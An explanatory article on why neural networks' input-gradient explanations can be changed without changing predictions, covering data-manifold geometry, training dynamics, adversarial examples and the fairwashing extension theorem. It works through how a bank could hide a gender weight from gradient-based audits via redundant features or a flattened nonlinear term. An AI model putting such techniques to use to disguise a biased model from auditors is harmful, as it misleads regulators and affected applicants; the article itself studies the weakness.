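# Why a network's input gradients can be changed without changing its predictions: behavior off the data manifold

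## Input gradients, the data manifold and the two parts of a gradient

People use gradient explanations to find out which parts of an input a neural network relied on. For an image classifier, the explanation is usually a heatmap that is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the network's score most. But two networks can give the same answer on every realistic input and still have entirely different gradient explanations. Under an assumption about the shape of the data, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier g there is another classifier g̃ with the same training, validation and test error, whose explanations closely match a picture chosen in advance. This is possible because realistic inputs fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and a gradient also measures how the score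 changes when an input moves out of that part, where nobody tests the network.

### The input gradient as an explanation

A classification network turns an input x, a list of D numbers, into one score per class, and g(x) is the score for the class in question. By convention, this is the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The input gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of the D partial derivatives ∂g/∂xᵢ. If the derivative for some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The derivatives, plotted either with their signs or as absolute values, form an attribution, or saliency map, which gives each input component a value meant to show how much it mattered.

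The reading has a known weakness even for an honest model. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero, if the score happens to be flat around x. Several popular methods therefore process the gradient further:

- Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel: xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ(x).
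- Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along the straight line from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to x: (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt. The scores add up to g(x) − g(x̄).
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input: (1/N) · Σⱼ ∇g(x + εⱼ), where each εⱼ is random Gaussian noise.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed, so that the total stays the same.

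These methods can disagree about the same model. Sarpong and Commey use the function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. The gradient and input × gradient are both (1, 1), so the input × gradient scores add up to 2. Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). None of these is a mistake, since each baseline sets a different comparison. Anders and colleagues found a different problem, in which changing the model changes the explanation even though the method and the model's outputs on the data stay the same.

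### The data manifold

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has grayscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so D = 784. Choosing the 784 values at random produces static, and almost never a digit. But many small changes to a real 2 leave it a 2, such as thickening the stroke, slanting the digit or lengthening the tail. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a series of such changes could probably turn any 2 into any other 2, whereas a route from a 2 to an 8 would likely pass through images that are neither.

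The data manifold is the surface that such steps trace out. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines a manifold as a smooth object in D-dimensional space on which k coordinates are enough to describe the neighborhood of any point. A curled sheet of paper in a room has k = 2 and D = 3.

Anders and colleagues explicitly assume that real data lie on or near such a surface, with k much smaller than D, and their theorem depends on this assumption. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls it controversial for natural images, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) still describes its validity as debated. The informal argument for it is the one just given for the digits. Random pixels hardly ever form an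 image, and changing any image's brightness or contrast a little gives another image close to it.

The dimension k of the surface on which the data lie can be estimated from the distances between a data point and its nearest neighbors, because the number of points within a small radius r grows roughly like r to the power k. Depending on the number of neighbors used, Pope and colleagues obtained estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. As a check, they generated images by varying only 10 of an image generator's inputs, and the estimate settled around 10.

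These numbers are probably too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates k using a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. When a little noise is added to an image, the model gives a direction back toward the data, which is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. If many such directions are collected around one image, the number of independent ones is D − k. On two sets of artificial images with a true k of 100, this method gave 100 and 98, while nearest neighbors gave between 34 and 40. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, compared with 13 or 14 from nearest neighbors.

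The estimates of 66 and 152 lean toward the upper end because each is the highest found for its digit. But *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar 97 for MNIST, with a standard deviation of 18, and about 30 when the images are reduced to 12 × 12 pixels. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the nearest-neighbor bias grows drastically with the true dimension. Diffusion estimates have theoretical gaps too. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) points out that the original proof for a related estimator covered only flat surfaces.

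Using a single k for a whole image set is also a simplification. Brown and colleagues found that common image sets fit a collection of separate manifolds of different dimensions better than one manifold, and that the class labels correspond fairly well to the separate manifolds. This barely affects the argument about gradients, which concerns one point at a time. The size of k matters more. If k is near 100 for MNIST, the manifold takes up about an eighth of the available dimensions, rather than the one or two percent that early estimates suggested. Most directions still lead off it, but k is less clearly "much smaller than D".

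### Splitting the gradient

At any point of the manifold there are k independent directions in which one can take a small step and stay on it, to a first approximation. Together they form the tangent space. The D − k directions perpendicular to it are the normal directions, and they lead off the manifold. Write P for the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent space; if the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, then P = UUᵀ. Every gradient splits into two perpendicular parts:

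∇g = P∇g + (I − P)∇g

For the smallest case, suppose an image has two pixels that are equally bright in all the data. The data then lie on the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, with D = 2 and k = 1. The tangent direction is (1, 1), the normal direction is (1, −1), and P replaces both components of a vector with their average.

Let the model be g = 3x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (3, 1), which a reader would take to mean that the first pixel matters three times as much as the second. The tangent part is (2, 2) and the normal part is (1, −1). On the data, where both pixels have the same value t, the output is 4t. That slope comes entirely from the tangent part, because a step of (1, 1) changes the output by 2 + 2 = 4 through the tangent part and by 1 − 1 = 0 through the normal part. The model g̃ = 4x₂ also outputs 4t on every data point, but its gradient is (0, 4), so only the second pixel appears to matter.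 Its tangent part is again (2, 2). Only the normal part differs, and a manipulator can set that part at will.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. For a small step v along the manifold, Pv = v, so the change in output ∇g · v equals (P∇g) · v and the normal part drops out. This picture leaves out curvature. On a curved manifold P changes from point to point, and for real images nobody knows it exactly. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* by generating their own data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, and then used its second half, the decoder, to generate new digits. The derivatives of the decoder give the tangent space at every generated image.

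### The tangent fraction and its random baseline

Bordt and colleagues measure how far an attribution E lies along the data by dividing the length of its tangent part by its whole length:

tangent fraction = ‖PE‖ / ‖E‖

The value is 1 if E lies in the tangent space and 0 if E is perpendicular to that space. In the two-pixel example, the value is 0.89 for the gradient of g and 0.71 for the gradient of g̃.

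Even a random vector has a tangent fraction above 0, so we need to know that baseline before calling a result high. If the D components of E are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, E has no preferred direction, and we can rotate the axes so that the first k span the tangent space. The squared length of E is then a sum of D squares with equal expected values, k of which belong to the tangent part. The expected tangent share of the squared length is therefore k/D, and for large D the tangent fraction is close to √(k/D).

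For the generated digits, k = 10 because the decoder takes 10 numbers, and D = 32 × 32 = 1,024, so the fraction is √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1. This fraction compares lengths, so only about 1 percent of the squared length lies along the data manifold. Nearly all of a random step is therefore normal to the manifold, which is why adding noise to an image takes it off the manifold.

| Images | D | k | Where k comes from | √(k/D) |
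|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 10 | by construction (Bordt and colleagues) | 0.10 |
| The same digits, enlarged to 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 10 | by construction (Bordt and colleagues) | 0.012 |
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 13 | nearest neighbors (Pope and colleagues) | 0.13 |
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 97 | diffusion model (*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*) | 0.35 |
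| ImageNet | 150,528 | 43 | nearest neighbors (Pope and colleagues) | 0.017 |

The two MNIST rows differ only in the estimate of k. A larger tangent space raises the tangent fraction of every vector, including random ones, so the fraction means little without the k used in the projection.

### Altering the model and altering the input

An earlier result sounds much like the claim about g and g̃ but works differently. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and changed the image. They looked for a small perturbation δ that minimizes

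‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, hᵗ is the target map and γ sets the balance. The first term pulls the explanation toward the target and the second keeps the output where it was. One technical obstacle was that networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives vanish and the search has nothing to follow. The researchers replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search and tested the finished image on the original network.

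They tested this on a VGG-16 network with ImageNet pictures, using 100 for each of six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP. In one example, a photograph of a dog was altered to produce the explanation map of a cat. The changes to the images were barely visible, every classification stayed the same, and the median change in output was around 0.001. Results were similar with three other architectures and with CIFAR-10.

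Their account of why this works also involves a surface, the set of all inputs for which one fixed network gives the same output. This surface is different from the data manifold. It has D − 1 dimensions, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. For softplus networks, they proved that the normalized gradient changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance traveled along the surface, and that the curvature shrinks as the softplus gets smoother. Accordingly, computing the explanation with a smoother softplus restored the original maps.

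Someone who controls the network can change the explanations of ordinary images by altering the network's weights once, without changing the images. The alteration also affects images that weren't used to make it. Inspecting the images for tampering would not reveal the change. The curvature bound doesn't help either, because it limits how much one network's gradient can vary between nearby inputs, not how much two networks' gradients can differ at the same input.

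## Why training leaves the normal part of the gradient undetermined

A manipulator can rewrite the normal part of a gradient because ordinary training puts no constraint on it. Training minimizes a loss, which for N examples has the form

(1/N) · Σᵢ C(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct answer for the input xᵢ, and C measures how far the output is from that answer. The network enters this formula only through its N output values, and its slope doesn't appear at all. Now take any function h that equals zero everywhere on the data manifold. The model g + h has the same loss as g, on the training set and on every test set from the same manifold, but its gradient is ∇g + ∇h. Since h doesn't change along the manifold, ∇h is normal there, and it can have any length. In the two-pixel example, h = −3(x₁ − x₂) is zero on all the data, and adding it turns g = 3x₁ + x₂ into g̃ = 4x₂.

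A finite set of examples doesn't fix the tangent slope either, because a function can wiggle between them. But a wrong slope along the manifold soon gives wrong outputs on other realistic inputs, which a test set can reveal, while a wrong slope in a normal direction causes no errors on such inputs.

Many functions fit the data equally well. The one a network learns depends on the training procedure, and for simple models we can work out exactly which one it is.

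### Linear models

For a linear model g(x) = w · x, the input gradient is the weight vector w at every input. Let the loss be the squared error, (1/2N) · Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the step

w ← w − (η/N) · Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Each term of the sum is a number (the model's current error on one example) times the data vector xᵢ. If all the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace through the origin, then (I − P)xᵢ = 0 for every example. The step therefore has no normal part, and (I − P)w keeps its initial value however long training lasts. A different loss only changes the numbers in front of the data vectors. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random examples per step, only leaves some of the vectors out.

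Suppose the correct output in the two-pixel example is 4t when both pixels have the value t. Training then has to bring the tangent part of w to (2, 2). If the initial weights are (1, −1), which are entirely normal, training ends at (3, 1), the model g. If they are (−2, 2), it ends at (0, 4), the model g̃. Both models come from ordinary training and fit the data perfectly, and their saliency maps differ only because their random initial weights did. Similarly, if a pixel is 0 in every training image, its weight never changes, so a saliency map shows the weight's initial value rather than anything learned about the pixel.

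He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, start from this linear case and go on to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. There the normal part of the overall weight vector does change, because the later layers rescale what the first layer passes on. For very small steps and suitably balanced initial weights, their equation for the overall weights reduces to

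rate of change of (I − P)w = c · (I − P)w

where the number c varies over time but is the same for all normal directions. Training can lengthen or shorten the normal part but can't turn it, so its direction still comes from the initial weights.

The argument doesn't cover Adam, an optimizer that rescales each component of the step separately. If the data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which is off that line. The step therefore changes the normal weight, even though that weight has no effect on the loss.

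### Weight decay and noisy data

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls the normal part toward zero. Each step now also multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). Nothing in the data offsets this in the normal directions, so after T steps the normal part is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial value. With η = 0.05 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, about 61 percent of it remains after 20,000 steps, and about 1 percent after 184,000. Lowering η during training slows the decay further. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) extends the calculation to deep linear networks. In that paper's scaling, each step multiplies the normal part of the first layer by (1 − ηλ/D).

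Real data lie near a low-dimensional surface rather than exactly on it, but these small deviations don't guarantee a small normal weight. He et al. add random noise of size σ in the normal directions. For linear regression with one tangent and one normal direction, this noise makes the best normal weight unique, but with N examples its size is of order 1/(σ√N). In a finite sample, the noise correlates slightly with whatever part of the labels the linear model can't fit, and because the noise is so small, fitting this chance correlation takes a large weight. To keep the weight from growing as σ shrinks, the number of examples has to grow like 1/σ². For σ = 0.01, it takes roughly 10,000 examples to bring the weight down to order 1.

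Training also approaches this best value slowly. In the linear model, each step removes a fraction of about ησ² of the remaining distance. With η = 0.05 and σ = 0.01, about 37 percent of the distance remains after 200,000 steps. He and colleagues prove a similar dependence on the noise for deep linear networks, and in their experiments ReLU networks needed far more data than linear ones to keep the normal slope small. A little noise gives the normal part a definite optimum, but a training run of ordinary length may end far from it.

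### Two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, carry the argument over to a nonlinear network. They make these assumptions:

- The network is g(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x), with m hidden units and no bias terms.
- The components of each wᵢ start as independent normal random numbers with variance 1/D. Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed.
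- Gradient descent, full or stochastic, trains the wᵢ on a two-class problem with the logistic loss.
- The data lie in a flat subspace of dimension k. Their number and arrangement within it don't matter.

A hidden unit is active at x if wᵢ · x is positive. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx for an active unit and zero for an inactive one. Both are multiples of the data vector x, so the normal part of every wᵢ keeps its initial value, as in the linear model. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) relies on the same lemma. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) derives a similar result for artificial data whose patches are built from a set of feature vectors. In that setting, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to all the features does not change during training.

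The input gradient at a data point is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, and its normal part is the sum of uᵢ(I − P)wᵢ. Training influences which units are active, but that depends only on the tangent parts of the weights, which are independent of the normal parts. The normal part of the gradient is therefore a sum of random vectors that training never touched. If a of the m units are active, its expected squared length is (a/m) · (D − k)/D. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(D−k)/16),

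‖(I − P)∇g(x)‖ ≥ √( a(D − k) / (2mD) )

We can estimate the size from their measurement that a flat subspace of 153 dimensions holds 95 percent of the variance of MNIST. This k is larger than most estimates of the manifold's own dimension, because a flat subspace has to contain all the bends of the manifold. With D = 784, k = 153 and half of the units active, the bound is about 0.45 and the typical value is about 0.63. The normal part gets larger as the data fill fewer dimensions.

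### From the normal gradient to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the network switch its answer. A large normal gradient suggests that such changes exist off the data manifold, but doesn't prove it, because a ReLU network's gradient can be quite different after a short step.

Melamed and colleagues construct a step that flips the sign of the network's output g(x). They add up the normal parts of all the units' weight vectors, whether or not the units are active, with a minus sign for units whose output weight is positive. These normal parts are random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to one another in many dimensions, so a step along the sum raises the input of each unit with a negative output weight and lowers the input of each unit with a positive one. A long enough step makes a positive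 output negative, and a step in the opposite direction makes a negative output positive. The direction doesn't depend on x, so the same two steps work for any data point in the subspace.

How long the step has to be depends on the output. The bound is

8√2 · |g(x)| · (m/a′) · √(D/(D − k))

where a′ counts the active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to g(x). Training with the logistic loss nearly stops once every example has a clearly correct output, so for the examples nearest the decision boundary |g(x)| grows at most like (log D)². The length of an image with pixel values of order 1 grows like √D, much faster. In high enough dimensions the change is thus small relative to the image.

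At the size of MNIST, however, the theorem guarantees very little. If a quarter of the units count toward a′, the bound is about 50 times the output, while the whole image has a length of around 28. The proof also requires D − k ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²D). This condition allows three hidden units for the MNIST numbers above and around 200 for ImageNet-sized inputs. Melamed and colleagues call it a limitation of their technique, though the lower bound on the gradient doesn't require it.

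Their experiments are better evidence for realistic sizes. They projected MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions and used them to train three-layer networks, which the proofs don't cover, dividing the initial weights of the first layer by larger and larger factors. After training, they attacked 200 random points and measured how large a change was needed to switch the label. Smaller initial weights made the networks more resistant to unrestricted attacks and to attacks in the normal directions, but made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace. We would expect this if the data determine the tangent slope and the normal slope is left over from initialization.

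Small initial weights and weight decay both shrink the normal part of the gradient in a model that no one has manipulated, but someone can still enlarge it later without reducing accuracy.

### Gradients from two training runs

If the normal part is left over from the initial weights, two networks trained on the same data from different initial weights should have unrelated normal parts. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, make this precise for the same kind of two-layer network. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the same input, the similarity of the two normal parts is with high probability at most of order 1/√(D − k), provided that the normal directions are a fixed share of all directions and the active units are a fixed share of all units. Two independent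 random vectors in D − k dimensions have a similarity of the same order. For the MNIST numbers above, 1/√(D − k) is about 0.04.

The same idea underlies some recent work on attacks meant to transfer between networks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes the failure of many such attacks to normal components that exploit quirks of the network used to compute them, and proposes suppressing these components. The paper offers this explanation as motivation for its method, not as a separately measured result.

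Melamed and Caruana turn their result into an explanation method for text, where nobody can take a small step along a tangent direction because there is nothing between one word and the next. The method needs no model of the data manifold, only a few extra training runs:

1. Train several more copies of the classifier from different initial weights.
2. Split the input gradient of each classifier into one piece per word. For movie reviews from the IMDB website, an input has 500 words with 64 numbers each, so D = 32,000.
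3. Discard the words whose gradient in the original classifier is longer than a threshold. Two inputs at a distance of about √D whose outputs differ by about 1 have an average slope of only 1/√D between them, so an unusually long gradient probably points off the manifold.
4. Among the remaining words, pick the ten whose gradients agree best across the classifiers, by the average absolute cosine similarity.

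In a negative review of a Steven Seagal film, the words with the longest gradients were neutral, whereas the new method picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious script for PowerShell, a command-line tool for administering Windows computers, routine network settings at the beginning had the longest gradients. The new method selected the commands that download hidden code, decode it and run it. The widely used explanation methods LIME and SHAP also chose mostly neutral words in both cases.

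The words do look more sensible, but the paper shows one example of each kind and no score over a whole test set. A sensible word also isn't necessarily one the classifier relied on. The classifier could respond strongly to an irrelevant word, and the length threshold might then remove the word an auditor needs to see. The step from the theorem to single words is also weakly justified. For the full IMDB gradient, with at least 26,000 normal directions, unrelated vectors have a similarity of around 0.006. For one word with 64 numbers, the average absolute similarity of unrelated vectors is about 0.1, so chance agreement is much harder to rule out.

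### The tangent fraction during training

Bordt and colleagues tracked the tangent fraction of an image classifier's gradient during training on their generated digits. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, was trained with Adam and reached a test accuracy above 99 percent. The tangent fraction started at the random level of about 0.1, rose quickly in the first steps and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. It averaged 0.31 in the trained network, so the normal part of the gradient was still about three times as long as the tangent part.

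The early rise fits the linear calculation, in which every step adds data vectors to the weights, increasing the tangent part and leaving the normal part unchanged. The labels only determine how much of each data vector is added, so the tangent fraction should grow somewhat even with meaningless labels. Bordt and colleagues found that when they trained on random labels, the gradient did pick up some of the manifold's structure.

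The later decline doesn't follow from the calculation. When the normal part is frozen, the fraction can fall only if the tangent part gets shorter. In a deeper network on a curved manifold, the normal part can also grow, as it can even in the deep linear networks that He and colleagues studied. The curve shows only the ratio of the two lengths, so we can't tell from it which happened. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, avoided the decline.

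Training can also influence the gradient's direction directly if the loss contains the gradient. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) adds a loss term that favors input gradients lying in a tangent space estimated from the decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It does this to study attacks that reconstruct private training images from a model, and reports that models are more vulnerable to these attacks when their loss gradients align better with the generator's manifold.

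### Curved manifolds

The exact results so far assume flat data, for which the normal directions are the same at every point. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one data point can be tangent at another. Training on data at the second point then changes the weights in that direction, so the normal part of the gradient at the first point can move away from its initial value. Training leaves the weights unchanged only in directions perpendicular to all of the data.

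A theorem by Bordt and colleagues gives an extreme example. For any D > 1, they construct a closed curve, a manifold with k = 1, that runs along the edges of a cube. Half of its length is parallel to the first coordinate axis and the other half is perpendicular to it. A point's class is the sign of its first coordinate, with a narrow gap around zero. The curve doesn't fit into any lower-dimensional flat subspace, so no direction is perpendicular to all the data.

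They then consider the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible margin for a given size of its weights. Earlier theory links it to the outcome of gradient training in extremely wide two-layer ReLU networks. On this curve it makes no test errors, and its gradient is the same at every data point and lies along the first axis. Its tangent fraction is therefore 1 on about half of the data and 0 on the other half (the theorem guarantees more than 49 percent for each, because the corners of the curve are rounded). A simulation with a two-layer network showed the same pattern. So a classifier can be perfectly accurate on the whole manifold while its gradient is completely tangent at some points and completely normal at others.

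But the normal gradients in this example point along the first coordinate, the only one that determines the class. They aren't random remnants of the initial weights, and a person who read them as an explanation would be right. A normal gradient can therefore contain correct information about the model and the task, and removing it here would leave nothing to display on half of the data. However, the loss doesn't constrain these gradients, because adding a function that is zero on the curve would change them without changing any prediction on the data.

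Most practical networks are deep and most interesting data are curved, but no general formula gives the normal part of the gradient that training produces in this case. Melamed and colleagues posed a version of the question as an open problem, asking when a small change normal to a curved manifold can change a trained network's prediction. The 2025 result on deep linear networks adds depth and weight decay, but only for data in a flat subspace.

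## How to change a gradient while keeping every prediction on the data

### A loan model with a hidden gender weight

Anders and colleagues give an example in which the manipulation takes one line of arithmetic. A bank uses logistic regression to decide on loans. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. The features are gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, scaled so that the highest income is 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The sum is therefore above 0.9 for every man and at most −0.8 for every woman, so with a cutoff at a probability of one half, the bank lends to all men and no women. The input gradient is the weight vector (0.9, 0.1), which reveals the discrimination because 90 percent of the total is on gender.

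The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid. Everyone pays the same rate, so taxes = 0.4 × income. The old model ignores the new feature and has the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0). Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add any multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights without changing a single score:

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 · (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

A woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2 had a score of −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85 before the change, and has a score of −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85 after it. But gender now makes up only 0.9/1401 of the gradient, or about 0.06 percent. For input × gradient, the share depends on the applicant. For a man with the same income, the three values are 0.9, 200.05 and −200, so gender's share is about 0.2 percent.

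The gender weight is still 0.9. It looks negligible only because Anders and colleagues scale each explanation so that its absolute values add up to 1, and the two financial weights are far larger. With a multiple of 10 instead of 1000, gender would still make up 6 percent of the explanation. The larger multiple also means that a tiny error in the tax figure could reverse a decision.

The same method works for any linear model whose data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, even if the subspace doesn't pass through the origin. Such data satisfy D − k equations of the form nᵢ · x = bᵢ, where the nᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the normal directions. The manipulator adds Σᵢ λᵢ(nᵢ · x − bᵢ) to the score. Setting λᵢ = nᵢ · (h − w), where w is the weight vector and h is the target map, makes the normal part of the gradient equal to that of h. As Anders and colleagues point out, every feature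 that depends linearly on the others adds another normal direction, so a bank can create these directions by adding redundant columns to its data.

With a nonlinear model, the bank could remove gender from the gradient altogether. Gender has only two values here, so the applicants lie on two parallel line segments, one for men and one for women. The only small step that leads from one possible applicant to another is a change in income with the matching change in taxes. Thus k = 1, and the gender direction is normal. Suppose the bank replaces the term 0.9 × gender with

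0.45 · (3 × gender − gender³)

This equals 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, as before, but its slope is zero at both values. Every applicant keeps the same score, and no weight is unusually large. The gradient is now (0, 0.1, 0), which is nonzero only for income, yet the model still refuses every woman. The entire effect of gender occurs between −1 and 1, where there are no applicants.

### The extension theorem

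Anders and colleagues prove that this is also possible on curved manifolds. Let M be a smooth data manifold that is closed as a set, let g be a smooth function, and choose a normal vector v(x) at each point x of M that varies smoothly with x. Then some smooth function G on the whole input space equals g on M, and its gradient at each point of M has tangent part P∇g and normal part v. By a standard textbook lemma, a smooth function on M can be extended to the surrounding space. The theorem shows that we can also choose the normal part of the extension's gradient on M. Anders and colleagues suspect that differential geometers would find this result obvious, but they could not find it in the literature.

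The theorem can prescribe the normal slopes because it does so only on M itself, and the function can adjust right next to M. Prescribing a gradient throughout an open region is usually impossible, because most vector fields are not the gradient of any function. For a field to be a gradient there, the derivative of its first component with respect to x₂ must equal the derivative of its second with respect to x₁, and so on for every pair.

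An explicit formula makes this visible. Let π(x) be the point of M nearest to x, and let v = (I − P)(h − ∇g), the normal part of the change that the manipulator wants. Near M, define

G(x) = g(x) + v(π(x)) · (x − π(x))

The formula requires the nearest point to be unique. For a circle of radius 1, it is unique everywhere except at the center, so the formula works up to a distance of 1, called the reach. *Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference* (2020) recalls Herbert Federer's theorem that the reach is positive for every bounded, closed surface that has no edge and is twice continuously differentiable. Leobacher and Steinicke (2018), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds*, prove that π is then continuously differentiable near M, and that its derivative at a point of M is P. Intuitively, the nearest point moves with x when x moves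 along the surface and stays fixed when x moves straight off it.

The proof now takes three steps:

1. On M, x and π(x) are the same point. The added term is zero there, and G = g.
2. Take a small step u from a point x on M. By the product rule, the change in the added term has two parts. The change in v contributes nothing, because its factor x − π(x) is zero. The change in x − π(x) is u − Pu = (I − P)u, which contributes v · (I − P)u. This equals v · u, because v is normal.
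3. The added term therefore has the gradient v, and ∇G = ∇g + (I − P)(h − ∇g) = P∇g + (I − P)h.

We can extend G to the whole space by multiplying the added term by a smooth function that equals 1 close to M and falls to 0 before the distance from M exceeds the reach. This function is constant close to M, so it doesn't affect the gradient there. Where it is 0, G equals g, so the two models differ only in a thin layer around the data.

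For example, let the data lie on the circle of radius 1, let g(x) = x₁ with the gradient (1, 0), and let the target be (0, 1) at every point. In terms of the distance r from the center and the angle θ, the formula gives

G = cos θ + (r − 1) · sin θ

On the circle, r = 1, so G = cos θ = x₁, as required. At the top of the circle, the gradient of G is (1, 1). The vertical slope now matches the target because the vertical direction is normal to the circle there. The horizontal direction is tangent, so it keeps its old slope of 1, although the target slope is 0. At the rightmost point, the gradient is (0, 0). The formula removes the old gradient, which is normal to the circle there, but can't add the target gradient, which is tangent.

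Anders and colleagues use a different proof. They cover M with small patches, choose coordinates in each patch that make M flat, add a linear term as in the loan example, and blend the patches using weights that add up to 1. This proof doesn't require a positive reach, so it also applies to surfaces that extend to infinity.

Both proofs assume that the data lie on a single smooth surface. If two pieces of the data cross, the outputs on each piece fix the slope along that piece. For two lines that cross in a plane, these slopes fix the whole gradient at the crossing point and leave little freedom to change it nearby. Brown and colleagues found that image sets are better described as several manifolds than as one, so this limit may apply to image sets where the manifolds meet.

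The theorem also covers input × gradient and the simplest form of LRP. To make input × gradient show the target, the manipulator sets the normal derivatives to hᵢ/xᵢ instead of hᵢ. This fails where xᵢ = 0, because that component of input × gradient is always zero, so the proof first shifts the data away from zero. On ReLU networks, this form of LRP gives the same result as input × gradient, so the same proof applies. The theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, because that method's path runs mostly off the manifold and the gradient on M doesn't determine the result.

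### How close the gradient gets to the target

The error that remains is the tangent part of the difference between the old gradient and the target. As a mean squared error over the D components, it is

MSE = ‖P(∇g − h)‖² / D

Anders and colleagues claim that the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most k/D. They assume that every component of both lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which they justify by noting that rescaling a map doesn't change the relative importance of its components. Corresponding components therefore differ by at most 1. The difference is zero in the D − k normal components, and its square is at most 1 in each of the k tangent components, so the squares sum to at most k and their mean is at most k/D.

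But in this argument, the limit of 0.5 applies to components along and across the manifold. If it applies to pixels instead, the bound can fail. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equally bright, suppose the gradient is (0.5, 0.5) and the target is (−0.5, −0.5). The difference, (1, 1), is entirely tangent to the manifold, so the manipulator can't reduce it. The mean squared error is 1, which exceeds the bound k/D = ½. With D pixels that are always equally bright, the error is still 1 but the bound is 1/D. Real images are similar in one respect, because a slight change in overall brightness is a tangent direction for them too.

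In terms of pixels, the claim holds on average. If ∇g − h has no preferred direction relative to the manifold, we can expect a share of k/D of its squared length to be tangent, and the manipulation removes the rest. But the gradients of trained networks do have a preferred direction. In the digit classifier of Bordt and colleagues, roughly a tenth of the gradient's squared length was tangent. A manipulator who wanted a blank map would leave that tenth in place, which is about ten times as much as the k/D estimate predicts.

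A bound of k/D on the mean squared error also doesn't by itself guarantee that a viewer will recognize a sparse target. Suppose the target is a drawing that covers 5 percent of the pixels with the value 0.5 and leaves the others at 0. A blank map then has an error of only 0.0125. For MNIST, k/D is 0.017 with the nearest-neighbor estimate k = 13 and 0.12 with the diffusion estimate k = 97, so the blank map satisfies the bound in both cases.

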